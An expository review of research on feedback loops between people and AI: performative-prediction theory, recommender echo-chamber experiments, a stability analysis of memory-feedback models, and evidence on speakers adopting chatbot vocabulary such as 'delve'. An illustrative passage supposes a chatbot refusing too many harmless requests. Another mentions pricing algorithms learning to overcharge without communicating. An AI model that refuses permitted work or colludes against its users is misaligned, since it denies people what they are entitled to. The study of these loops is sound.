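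The original theorem assumes that people react only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the past matter too. If viewers move only a fifth of the way towards their new viewing time each round, the first example still ends at 20, but takes longer to get there. Slow reactions can even stabilise a system that would otherwise overshoot. Habits are more likely to destabilise it. In one of the paper's examples, people's behaviour depends equally on what they did last time and on the prediction, and the weight on each must be below one half, instead of below 1, for the system to settle. If viewing equalled 10 minutes plus half of last time's viewing plus half the prediction, it would grow by 10 minutes every round.

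Developers may also see only part of what people do. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay a loan only if it grants them one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such partial records can undermine the guarantee of convergence. A chatbot company is in a similar position if it learns only from the answers that users rate.

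Convergence can be a form of lock-in. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describes a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model only on the chosen ones, and users' tastes drift towards whatever the model typically produces. The system can settle on any possible output. An output with a large enough initial advantage takes over everything the model produces, and users come to prefer it. The system is then stable in the mathematical sense. The developer must keep mixing in enough outside data for the system to have a single equilibrium that doesn't depend on the starting point.

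### What could push the loop back

Supporters of this view can point to four corrective forces. The first is that users notice a model's habits and avoid them, as the declining use of "delve" in 2024 suggests. In the equations, this makes people's response smaller or negative. A mildly negative response helps the system settle, but a strongly negative one makes it overshoot. For example, if everyone stopped using a phrase as soon as a model favoured it, the next model would underuse it and writers might take it up again.

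Developers can also revise their models by adding a penalty like Hardt's, or by correcting for their own influence, as Ensign and colleagues did in the policing simulation. For populations that react slowly, Brown and colleagues suggest leaving a model in place until people's behaviour has stopped changing, and only then retraining. All of these options depend on someone recognising that a correction is needed. Retraining alone won't move a system away from a bad resting point, because retraining at that point leaves the model unchanged.

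Competition gives dissatisfied users somewhere else to go, and a rival's answer may expose a mistake. This works best when the rivals make different mistakes. Companies that train on much the same web text will share some errors, so a user who consults three chatbots may get the same wrong answer from all of them. Competing systems can also learn to accommodate each other. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite work in which pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than a competitive market would allow.

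Outside evidence is probably the most dependable of the four, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the loop. A program can crash or a roof repair can overrun regardless of what people and models agreed beforehand. Hardt's theorem shows that even a weak signal of this kind can eventually prevail if it keeps arriving and training limits the model's influence. Outside evidence helps least in politics and long-range prediction, where there are no prompt results to check against.

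Trivedi and colleagues accept that people change their behaviour and institutions change their rules in response to AI, as financial regulators have repeatedly done with algorithmic trading. They think these reactions can correct problems, but can also move a system into a worse arrangement that is hard to leave. Laws may also take years to adapt to a model that developers can change in days.

### Experiments on recommenders and echo chambers

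Recommenders are the closest precedent, because they and their users have been adapting to each other for years. Critics predicted that recommenders would create echo chambers, in which people see only views they already hold and become more extreme.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). They built a website that looked and worked like YouTube so they could control its recommendations, and they gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered surveys about their views. The recommendations substantially changed what people watched, but Liu and colleagues detected no short-term polarizing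 effect on their attitudes.

Another study of YouTube suggests that users' own choices may matter more than the algorithm. Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do. If so, the recommender counteracted the drift towards extreme videos rather than reinforcing it.

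An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find that changing how much hostility users saw in their feeds affected how they felt about the other political side. It ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election. A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain argues that the result helps explain the mixed record, because changing how much ideological content people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable impact. The researcher also warns that the participants' feeds were already full of politics and that the effects were short-term. Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews of the wider literature have not reached a definite conclusion.

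The YouTube results fit the idea that people respond weakly to recommendations, at least in their political attitudes. But a platform retrains on what people watch, not on their attitudes, and the recommendations did change what people watched. The experiments also left out half of the loop, because Liu and colleagues set the recommendations themselves and never used participants' choices to train a new recommender. A small effect after 23 minutes is also weak evidence about years of use, when habits have time to build up.

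Chatbots differ from recommenders in ways that make the comparison weaker still. A recommender selects among videos that other people made, while a chatbot writes its own answers and can reply to objections. Many people already have firm opinions when they watch a political video, but they often ask chatbots about things on which they have none. Qiu and colleagues also point out that recommenders adapt to each user, whereas developers mostly tune chatbots to please all their users at once. The echo-chamber experiments looked for people moving apart, but if a chatbot drew everyone towards the same opinion, a measure of polarization would show an improvement.

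## The view that stability depends on memory and the strength of feedback

A developer can keep correcting a chatbot after the original problem is gone. Suppose a chatbot refuses too many harmless requests. Users complain, and the developer tunes each new version on the whole archive of complaints. Eventually the chatbot refuses about as often as users want, but the archive is still mostly complaints about refusals, so the next version refuses even less. Users now complain that it helps with things it shouldn't, but it takes many of these complaints to outweigh the old ones. Every complaint was fair when the user made it. The chatbot overshoots because old complaints keep their weight for too long, or because the developer reacts to them too strongly.

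On this view, a loop is stable if its memory fades faster than its feedback builds up. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, states this as an exact condition. The paper is a single-author preprint about coordination in general, and its intended applications include markets, supply chains and groups of AI agents. Grassi chose the equations for ease of analysis and did not fit them to data. They can still represent users and a chatbot, because the shared memory can be any lasting record, and Grassi lists datasets as one example.

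### The equations

Two agents each take an action, which is a single number. The difference between the actions is d, and the shared memory of past differences is S. At each step:

new S = (1 − γ) × S + β × d

new d = d − 4ηβ × S

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Possible meaning for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| d | Disagreement between the two agents | How much more often the chatbot refuses than users want |
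| S | Memory of past disagreement | Stored complaints about refusals, minus complaints about the opposite |
| γ | Fraction of the memory that fades each step | How quickly old complaints lose weight in training |
| β | Strength of the link between disagreement and memory | How readily users complain, and how much pressure each complaint creates |
| η | How far each agent moves under a given pressure | How strongly the developer and users respond |

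The factor of 4 has two sources. Grassi derives the pressure on each agent from the square of S, which makes it 2βS. Both agents then move by η times that pressure, in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by 4ηβS. In the chatbot example, the developer makes the chatbot less cautious while users get used to some of its refusals. If the two sides responded at different rates, η would be the average of the two rates.

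The agents move by equal and opposite amounts, so their average never changes. Stability in this model therefore means only that the two sides come to agree.

### Where the limit comes from

The two equations combine into one. The change in d at the next step is −4ηβ times the new S. Substituting the first equation for the new S, and using the fact that −4ηβS is the change in d at the present step, gives

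d(t+2) = (2 − γ) × d(t+1) − (1 − γ + 4ηβ²) × d(t)

To see whether d shrinks, look for solutions in which each step multiplies it by the same number, λ. That number must satisfy

λ² − (2 − γ)λ + (1 − γ + 4ηβ²) = 0

This equation has two roots, λ₁ and λ₂, whose sum is 2 − γ and whose product is 1 − γ + 4ηβ². If feedback is weak enough that 4ηβ² ≤ γ²/4, both roots are real and positive. The product (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) equals 4ηβ², which is positive, so the roots are either both below 1 or both above it. Their sum is less than 2, so both are below 1 and the gap shrinks to zero.

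With stronger feedback the roots are complex numbers, which means that d swings back and forth. Each step then multiplies the square of the swings' size by the product of the roots. The swings shrink if that product is less than 1:

1 − γ + 4ηβ² < 1, or **4ηβ² < γ**

The weak-feedback case always satisfies this condition too, so the condition covers every positive β. At each step, fading removes γ and feedback adds 4ηβ², so the system is stable if γ is larger. If the memory never fades, γ is 0 and even the weakest feedback produces growing swings.

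Grassi states the same condition, but it does not follow from the determinant printed in the paper. The paper gives the determinant, which should equal the product of the roots, as (1 − ηα)(1 − γ) + 2ηβ². This includes a damping term, α, that is not in the update equations, and has a 2 where the equations give a 4. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the correct limit on β is the square root of 0.1/0.04, or 1.58. The printed determinant without α gives a limit of 2.24. Grassi reports that the simulated system diverges at β = 1.65, which is consistent with a limit of 1.58 but not with 2.24.

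The next table starts with a gap of 10 and an empty memory, and sets β at 1.55, just below the limit.

| Step | Memory S | Gap d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 47.9 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 30.2 | −6.9 |
| 11 | −14.0 | −9.8 |

The gap closes between steps 5 and 6, but the memory is then near its peak, so the pressure continues. By step 11 the two sides are almost as far apart as at the start, in the opposite direction. A full swing takes about 20 steps. Each swing is slightly smaller than the last if the system is below the limit, and slightly larger if it is above.

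Grassi also simulates a memory of limited capacity, in which the stored signal levels off as it grows. The gap still shrinks to almost nothing. Limited capacity can keep swings from growing forever, but it doesn't change the threshold at which they start, because a small signal stays well below the capacity and behaves as it would without the limit.

At β = 0.5, making memory fade faster by raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the system further from the stability limit, but it then takes 88 steps instead of 21 to recover from a disturbance. Recovery is slower because complaints lose their influence before the developer has done much about them.

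### Slow recovery as a warning

A system close to the stability limit recovers slowly from a disturbance. The disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size in 21 steps at β = 0.5, 97 steps at β = 1.41 and 512 steps at β = 1.55. Close to the limit, this recovery time is roughly 2/(γ − 4ηβ²), so halving γ − 4ηβ² doubles it.

Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". They use it as an early-warning signal because it can appear in ordinary fluctuations before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a simple system with one variable receives random shocks with a variance of 1 at every step. If half of each deviation remains at the next step, the variable's variance is 1.3. If 95 per cent remains, the variance is about 10, and if 99 per cent remains, about 50. The correlation between each value and the one before it, called autocorrelation,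 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.99. An observer who didn't know the system's equations could therefore suspect that recovery was slowing if both measures rose.

Grassi proposes using these signals to detect an approaching breakdown of coordination, and claims that the number governing recovery rises steadily with β. The update equations don't support this claim. If β is 0, a disagreement lasts forever because nobody responds to it. Recovery gets faster as β rises to 0.25, where it takes about 20 steps, and slows as β rises further. The table shows what happens when shocks with a variance of 1 hit the gap at every step.

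| β | Steps to recover | Variance of the gap | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 239 | 130 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 11 | 0.951 |
| 1.41 | 97 | 26 | 0.942 |
| 1.55 | 512 | 132 | 0.948 |

The variance is nearly the same at 0.1 and at 1.55, but the two systems need opposite treatment. At 0.1 the two sides hardly react to their disagreement and would do better to react more. At 1.55 a slightly stronger reaction would make the swings grow. Someone who saw only slow recovery or high variance could easily choose the wrong remedy. A long enough record would distinguish the two systems, because the gap changes sign about every ten steps at 1.55 but can keep the same sign for a hundred steps or more at 0.1.

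Autocorrelation does not help show how close this model is to the stability limit. Grassi expects it to approach 1 there, but the equations give 0.95, about the same as at β = 0.5. It stays below 1 because each swing lasts 20 steps, so each value differs noticeably from the last, however slowly the swings die out.

Early-warning signals have a mixed record in other fields. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that critical slowing down can show when engineered feedback systems, such as aircraft and robots, are nearing instability, even without an accurate model of the system. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a study that recorded emotions ten times a day over 239 days and found that the signals increased before a shift into depressive symptoms. It cautions that in noisy biological systems, slowing down doesn't always mean that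 a transition is coming. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports that researchers did not find the signal where they might have expected it.

Sometimes the signals are misleading. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which the range of states that lead back to equilibrium narrows while the pull toward equilibrium strengthens. Variance and autocorrelation then fall, rather than rise, before the system jumps to a different equilibrium. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude from a review of such cases that sudden shifts and slowing down can each occur without the other. They add that slowing down is hard to detect statistically even when it is present.

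Detection would be harder still with chatbots, because there are few steps to observe. If each step were a weekly round of tuning, a 512-step recovery would take almost ten years. Estimating the variance of such slow fluctuations would take several times as long, and the developer would surely have changed how it trains its models by then.

### Growing swings and lock-in

Growing swings come from late corrections, while lock-in comes from reinforcing feedback. Grassi's condition covers only growing swings, because the memory in the model always opposes the disagreement.

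With one sign changed, the model describes reinforcement. Now d is an error that people and a chatbot share, and S is the amount of stored text that contains it. Both learn from this text, so S increases d instead of reducing it. The error grows at any positive β. With γ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and β = 0.5, it eventually grows by 6 per cent a step. Raising γ to 0.9 slows this to 1 per cent but doesn't stop it, because people and the chatbot still hold the error after the old text has lost its influence.

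An anchor can stop the growth. If people check against the world and remove a fraction, a, of the shared error at each step, then (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) becomes aγ − 4ηβ². This must be positive for the error to die out, so the condition is

4ηβ² < aγ

If a and γ are both 0.1, the limit on β is 0.5, less than a third of the limit for growing swings. Doubling either the checking or the fading doubles the maximum value of 4ηβ² at which the system is stable, but without checking, no rate of fading can make it stable. The claim that memory must fade faster than feedback builds is therefore incomplete when feedback is reinforcing. The lock-in threshold that Qiu and colleagues derived also concerns reinforcing feedback, but in their case the feedback acts through people's growing confidence.

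Growing swings can also be easier to notice from outside than an error that people and a chatbot share. The swings keep prompting complaints, first in one direction and then in the other, while the shared error may prompt none.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find both kinds of failure in a model explicitly about people and AI. The model tracks two human abilities that support each other, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and knowledge gained through learning. Scores are on an IQ scale, where the average is 100. Without AI, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105. AI can strengthen or weaken each ability's effect on itself and on the other, and more capable AI changes these effects more.

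In one scenario, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, perhaps because people hand over thinking they would have learned from. Knowledge settles at a lower level and supports reasoning less, so reasoning declines too. As the AI's capability grows, the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear, leaving no equilibrium with a positive level of knowledge. Recovery from small disturbances slows beforehand, an effect known as critical slowing down. If AI instead strengthens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, both abilities settle above their original levels because they support each other, even when AI also weakens reasoning directly.

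This model produces swings only under stranger conditions, in which AI reverses one of the effects so that knowledge hinders reasoning instead of supporting it. Reasoning then builds knowledge, knowledge suppresses reasoning, and if damping is weak enough, the two cycle permanently. In Jolakoski and colleagues' example, each cycle lasts 31.5 years and reasoning scores range from 8.6 to 42.6. Even the highest score is almost four standard deviations below the human average. They present the cycle as a structural possibility, and it is hard to read it as anything more. The loss of equilibrium needs less extreme assumptions, but it also depends on effects of AI that they varied by hand.

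In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulate a related transition with human cognition, data quality and model capability as the three variables.

### The extension to continuous time

A second paper followed in June 2026. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems in Continuous Time*, replaces the separate steps with continuous change and puts memory in two places. Agents now have connections, which strengthen when the agents are in similar positions and fade at rate γ. The shared memory S fades at its own rate, μ. The new condition for stability is

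4β² < 2ημγ²

Grassi describes the second condition as a generalisation of the first and concludes that memory must fade faster than feedback grows in both physical and social systems. But the two conditions describe different mechanisms, although they use the same symbols and have a similar form. In the first model, a larger η made the agents overreact to the shared memory, which reduced stability. In the second, η is the speed at which each agent returns to its own preferred position, so a larger η increases stability.

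The proof also has a gap. One step needs to bound a term that grows with the fourth power of the agents' positions, but the printed version drops a square and treats the term as growing with the second power. That is valid only while the squares of the positions add up to no more than 1, and in the paper's own simulation the agents start at 2 and −2, so the sum is 8. Even a sound proof would show only that the system is stable when the condition holds. Grassi leaves open whether larger groups become unstable as soon as it fails. The two simulations don't show whether stability ends at the predicted limit, which is 1.41 in that example, because they test only β = 0.1, where the system settles, and β = 3, where it doesn't.

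The papers also differ on whether the number of agents matters. The first condition doesn't depend on it, and Grassi simulated a million agents who still converged. In the second paper, the permitted β falls in proportion as the number of agents grows, because S adds up contributions from every pair. Dividing S by the number of agents would remove this dependence, much as fixing the AI's total weight on people removed it from the lock-in threshold.

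A more direct translation of the first model into continuous time is always stable. In this version, S changes at the rate −γS + βd, and d changes at the rate −4ηβS. The quantity 4ηS² + d² then changes at the rate −8ηγS², which is never positive, so the swings can only shrink, however strong the feedback is. The growing swings in the first model therefore come from its steps, because both sides act on the memory as it stood at the start of a step and can't react to anything new until the next one.

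With steps of length h, the original condition becomes h × 4ηβ² < γ. If a developer updated a model twice as often and changed it half as much each time, 4ηβ² could be twice as large before the system became unstable. Feedback that is harmless when a chatbot's saved notes carry it into the next conversation could therefore cause growing swings when it takes effect only in the next major model. This suggests that the delay between a disagreement and the response to it matters as much as how fast the memory fades.

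### Attempts to measure the quantities

Nobody has fitted Grassi's equations to people using a chatbot, and Grassi lists the lack of empirical calibration as a limitation. Jolakoski and colleagues' model would need a multi-year record of how people's cognition changes under sustained AI use, and they say they know of none.

The nearest attempt is *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 297,915 learners on a tutoring platform. It gives each learner two scores that change over time. One measures whether the learner's recent answers were better or worse than expected for those questions. The other measures whether the learner's activity on the platform dealt with topics they had been getting wrong. The paper then calculates how the scores moved, on average, from one submitted set of questions to the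 next.

For most combinations of scores, learners who started close together tended to move closer still, as they would in a stable system. These combinations accounted for 77.6 per cent of learners' time in the range where the researchers could calculate this. That range excludes the extremes of the answer score, where learners spent more than a quarter of their time. A simple model with four main terms, one of which pulls the answer score back after it moves, reproduced the average movements of learners it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.946.

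Some of this stability comes from how the researchers built the scores. Both are running averages in which old evidence fades over about ten days, and such averages tend to drift back towards the middle whatever people do. To allow for this, Wu, Fang and colleagues shuffled the new evidence among comparable situations and recalculated the movements. The real data still showed more convergence than the shuffled data, so part of the effect is genuine. But they chose the ten-day memory themselves, so it isn't an estimate of γ. Because they treat learner and platform as one system, the results also don't show how strongly each responds to the other.

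Zhou, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics*, offer weaker evidence about conversation. They labeled about 14,700 turns from an existing set of Chinese dialogues for emotion, memory and other features, measured how persistent each feature was, and report that some were clearly more persistent than others. This may bear on what lasts within a dialogue, but they didn't estimate how strongly a change on one side produces a change on the other.

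If Grassi's first model were right, regular measurements of the gap d would be enough to check the stability condition, without measuring η and β separately. In the model's equation, each value of d depends on the previous two. The two coefficients, 2 − γ and 1 − γ + 4ηβ², give both sides of the condition. For a chatbot, this would mean asking users and every new version the same questions in the same way for years. No such series seems to be public.

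## Do people keep the words they pick up from chatbots?

There may be no public record of how much users and chatbots disagree over the years, but the words people use are well recorded. Researchers can count "delve" in millions of papers and recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Picking up a word from a chatbot matters less than picking up a belief, but the vocabulary record is now long enough to show that some of people's response to a chatbot is fading.

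### Why writing is weak evidence

The largest record of changing word use is in scientific writing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 for common words whose frequency changed course after 2022. Of the 14,484 words they tested, 796 surged, including "underscore" and "emphasize". Another 199 declined, including "good" and "happen", and 71 rose and then dropped back. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. Together, the affected words make up 7 per cent of the common words tested. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligibly small, but they are comparing it with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, most of which must be names and rare technical terms.

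These counts don't show whether scientists learned the words, because a chatbot may have written the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the share of mathematics publications using "delve" rose from 0.02 per cent in 2022 to 0.72 per cent in 2024. People rarely change their vocabulary that fast, so most of the increase probably comes from text that chatbots wrote.

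Most of this research covers English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for a similar effect in news writing. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the real ones. In 26 of the 34 languages, the 20 words the model overused most were more common in 2023 and 2024 than before. Across all 34, these words became 15 per cent more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5 per cent rarer. Use of the overused words rose 71 per cent in German and 26 per cent in English, but fell about 30 per cent in Japanese and 33 per cent in Persian. The mix of sites in the study's news archive varies between years, and Juzek could not correct for that. It is also impossible to tell from news text alone whether a journalist or a chatbot chose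 a word.

Formal speech is only slightly better evidence, because people often read it from a script. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared talks at a machine-learning conference in 2024 with talks from 2021 and 2022. The use of a group of words that ChatGPT favours had risen well beyond normal variation, but the speakers may have prepared their talks with ChatGPT. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises a similar problem for politicians, who have long relied on human speech-writers and can now use a chatbot without telling anyone.

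Unscripted conversation is better evidence. Someone who says "delve" without notes has had to retrieve the word from memory.

### How the podcast study works

Yakura and colleagues ran the largest study of unscripted speech. They first released it in 2024, and much of the press coverage quotes older versions. The July 2026 version uses more podcasts and a stricter test of whether people were speaking freely.

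To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo to polish, improve or clarify thousands of scientific abstracts. They then gave each word a "GPT score":

GPT score = ln(odds that a revised text contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

The odds are the share of texts with the word divided by the share without it. If a word appears in 1 per cent of the originals and 10 per cent of the revised versions, its odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, so its score is ln 11, or 2.4. A score of zero means that the word is equally common in the originals and the revised versions. Nobody knows what mix of models and prompts people used, so Yakura and colleagues calculated the score for 1,000 random mixes and took the median. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that revision multiplied its odds by more than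 50.

Yakura and colleagues then collected English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They used software to check ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept episodes where it found at least two speakers and four exchanges between them. This left 931,450 episodes, some of which were probably scripted interviews. To filter these out, the researchers trained a classifier on clips from 399 episodes that three people had rated for spontaneity, based on hesitations, repetitions, filler words and misused words. The classifier was about 90 per cent accurate at the chosen cut-off, and left 824,634 episodes totalling 737,083 hours.

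The researchers transcribed everything with the same software because YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden increase in "um" from May 2020, which probably came from a new transcription model rather than a change in how people spoke. They also excluded irrelevant meanings, so a mention of Taylor Swift didn't count as a use of "swift".

To separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that changed, Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control for each word, which is an estimate of how often people would have used it if ChatGPT had not been released. They made each estimate from a weighted mix of other words' frequencies. For "delve", they looked for words whose frequency had followed a similar path in the six years before the release. They excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning, because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They also excluded words that ChatGPT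 clearly favours or avoids.

The resulting mix for "delve" is 24 per cent "arc", 20 per cent "dose", 16 per cent "convey", 12 per cent "trauma", 11 per cent "Mars" and smaller amounts of other words. These words have mostly unrelated meanings, but their combined frequency closely matched that of "delve" until ChatGPT came out. Their combined frequency after that is used to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

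Yakura and colleagues then repeated the procedure for 100 other words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. "Delve" departed from its synthetic control more sharply than any of the 100 did, relative to how well each word's control had fitted before the release.

### What rose in podcasts

From December 2023 to May 2024, 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control. The table compares this with other kinds of podcast and with the latest six months of data. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

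| Podcasts | "Delve", months 13 to 18 | "Delve", November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology. Business is borderline, and in the other categories the estimated rise could easily be due to chance. Scientists and programmers started using ChatGPT early and read a lot of text written with it, so it makes sense that the effect is strongest in their fields.

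Even in those podcasts, "delve" remained rare. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) counted about three uses per million words in a separate set of science and technology podcasts from before 2022. At 9,000 words an hour, that is one "delve" every 38 hours, and a 44 per cent rise would make it one every 26.

The effect extended beyond "delve". Yakura and colleagues examined the 36 words in the top 1 per cent of GPT scores, and 28 of them rose relative to their synthetic controls, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7 per cent a year faster than expected, while random sets of the same size rarely exceeded 3 per cent.

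Anderson and colleagues reached a similar overall result with much less data. They compared 22.1 million words from before and after 2022, taken from 17 podcasts that they had checked for unscripted speech. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23 per cent more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, close to the larger study's figure. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but the word appeared only a few dozen times in each period, so a real rise of that size would be hard to detect. Lex Fridman's show supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards, so the habits of its host and guests may have affected the result.

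The two studies' results differ for some words. "Crucial" and "groundbreaking" are among the words that rose most clearly in Yakura and colleagues' analysis, but Anderson and colleagues found that they became 25 and 41 per cent rarer, respectively. This may be partly because Anderson and colleagues compared averages without estimating each word's existing trend. If "crucial" was already declining before 2022, it could have become rarer and still been more common than that trend predicted. The average across many words is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

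### Whether speakers learned the words from ChatGPT

Some of these words were already becoming more common before 2022. ChatGPT's training on human text and ratings could have led it to favour words that were coming into fashion anyway. The synthetic control partly addresses this objection because it follows each word's earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, using only data from before ChatGPT. The average acceleration among the top 36 words was larger for the true date than for any of the false ones. ChatGPT could still have amplified an existing taste for these words, but the acceleration came when it was released.

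Undisclosed scripts are harder to rule out. Episodes average 54 minutes, but the classifier is run on only twelve and a half minutes from the middle. An episode seems to count as using "delve" if anyone says it at any point. If a host read out a ChatGPT-written introduction containing "delve" and then talked freely, the episode would pass the screen and add to the count. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the podcasts also contain advertisements and prepared questions, but say these make up only a small part of each episode. Even a small part could affect the count for a word that comes up once in 38 hours.

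Some evidence counts against the idea that podcast hosts were reading scripts written by chatbots. When Yakura and colleagues removed the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most, which would include any with a stock introduction containing the word, the increase hardly changed. Words that ChatGPT avoids also did not decline in podcasts, as they should have if chatbots had written whole episodes. Bekkerman and colleagues found that two such words, "good" and "happen", had declined in papers. The lack of a decline in podcasts doesn't rule out scripted introductions, because an hour of conversation will still contain "good" whatever the host read out first. Counting "delve" only in the middle of each episode would be a better test.

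People may also have learned the words from each other or from AI-assisted articles, and the podcast data can't distinguish these routes from direct copying. All three routes start with ChatGPT, so they count as effects of its release, but the route affects how long a word lasts. If people mostly copy a chatbot, a word should fade when the chatbot stops using it, but it could persist if they copy each other.

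Human-to-human spread could also undermine the synthetic control, which assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of words such as "arc" and "dose". Yakura and colleagues accept that ChatGPT could have affected the whole language to some degree, but they argue that the gap between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences.

### What a short experiment adds

The preregistered picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues avoids the problem of earlier trends by randomizing the chatbot's word choices. It used 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "repair" and "fix". Each of the 496 participants encountered nine pairs, and the chatbot used one randomly chosen synonym from each. Participants whose chatbot said "sofa" can therefore be compared with those whose chatbot said "couch", and earlier trends would affect both groups equally.

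During the game, participants used the chatbot's synonym 61 per cent of the time, the alternative 17 per cent, and neither in the remaining cases. After three minutes of puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, using its synonym 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The gap between the two had shrunk from 44 points to about 35, so roughly four fifths of the effect remained. The effect was smaller when participants then saw both synonyms on a screen and chose between them. They picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

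Yakura and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the words had become entrenched in participants' vocabulary, but the experiment only tested word choice within the game. Participants recorded their final descriptions for another player who would supposedly see them in a later round. Someone could reasonably keep calling something a "sofa" in a game where the other player had always called it that, and go back to "couch" at home. People also copy each other's words, and Yakura and colleagues say that the effect is about as large as in studies of conversation between humans. Their experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people copy a chatbot more readily than they copy a person. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites earlier work in which speakers copied a partner's words more when they believed it was a computer.

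The experiment also lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show what years of chatbot use do. More than half of the participants who used chatbots did so more than once a day. Repeated exposure might make a word feel like the speaker's own, or people might tire of it. The synonyms in the experiment were also ordinary words that nobody associates with AI, so participants had no reason to avoid them. A speaker in 2026 might well avoid "delve". Anderson and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require following the same speakers over time and recording how much chatbot language they encounter and whether their own word choices change. It would be simpler to invite the experiment's participants back after a month and ask them to describe pictures in a different setting.

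### Why "delve" fell

By the winter of 2025–26, the rise in "delve" had disappeared. Yakura and colleagues say that the word settled below its level from before ChatGPT. The estimates in the table are all negative, but only the interval for all categories combined excludes zero. For science and technology podcasts, the interval runs from 35 per cent below the synthetic control to 8 per cent above it. The evidence that the increase ended is therefore stronger than the evidence that the word became rarer than it would have been without ChatGPT. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their synthetic controls.

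Writing shows the same contrast. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) counted words in the abstracts of journals from the publisher MDPI:

| Share of abstracts containing the word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| "crucial" | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| "underscore" | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
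| "enhance" | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

The use of "delve" may have fallen because the models changed. When GPT-3.5-turbo revised arXiv abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The factor was 100 for GPT-4-turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses the word slightly less than human authors do, with a factor of 0.7. ChatGPT's free users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in May 2024, so they would have seen "delve" much less often after that.

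However, the timing doesn't fit a purely technical explanation. Geng and Trotta noted that "delve" began to decline in arXiv abstracts before GPT-4o's release. GPT-4o still overused the word heavily, yet Anderson and colleagues found that it had fallen from 22 to 15 uses per million words in PubMed abstracts by early 2025, months before GPT-5 was available.

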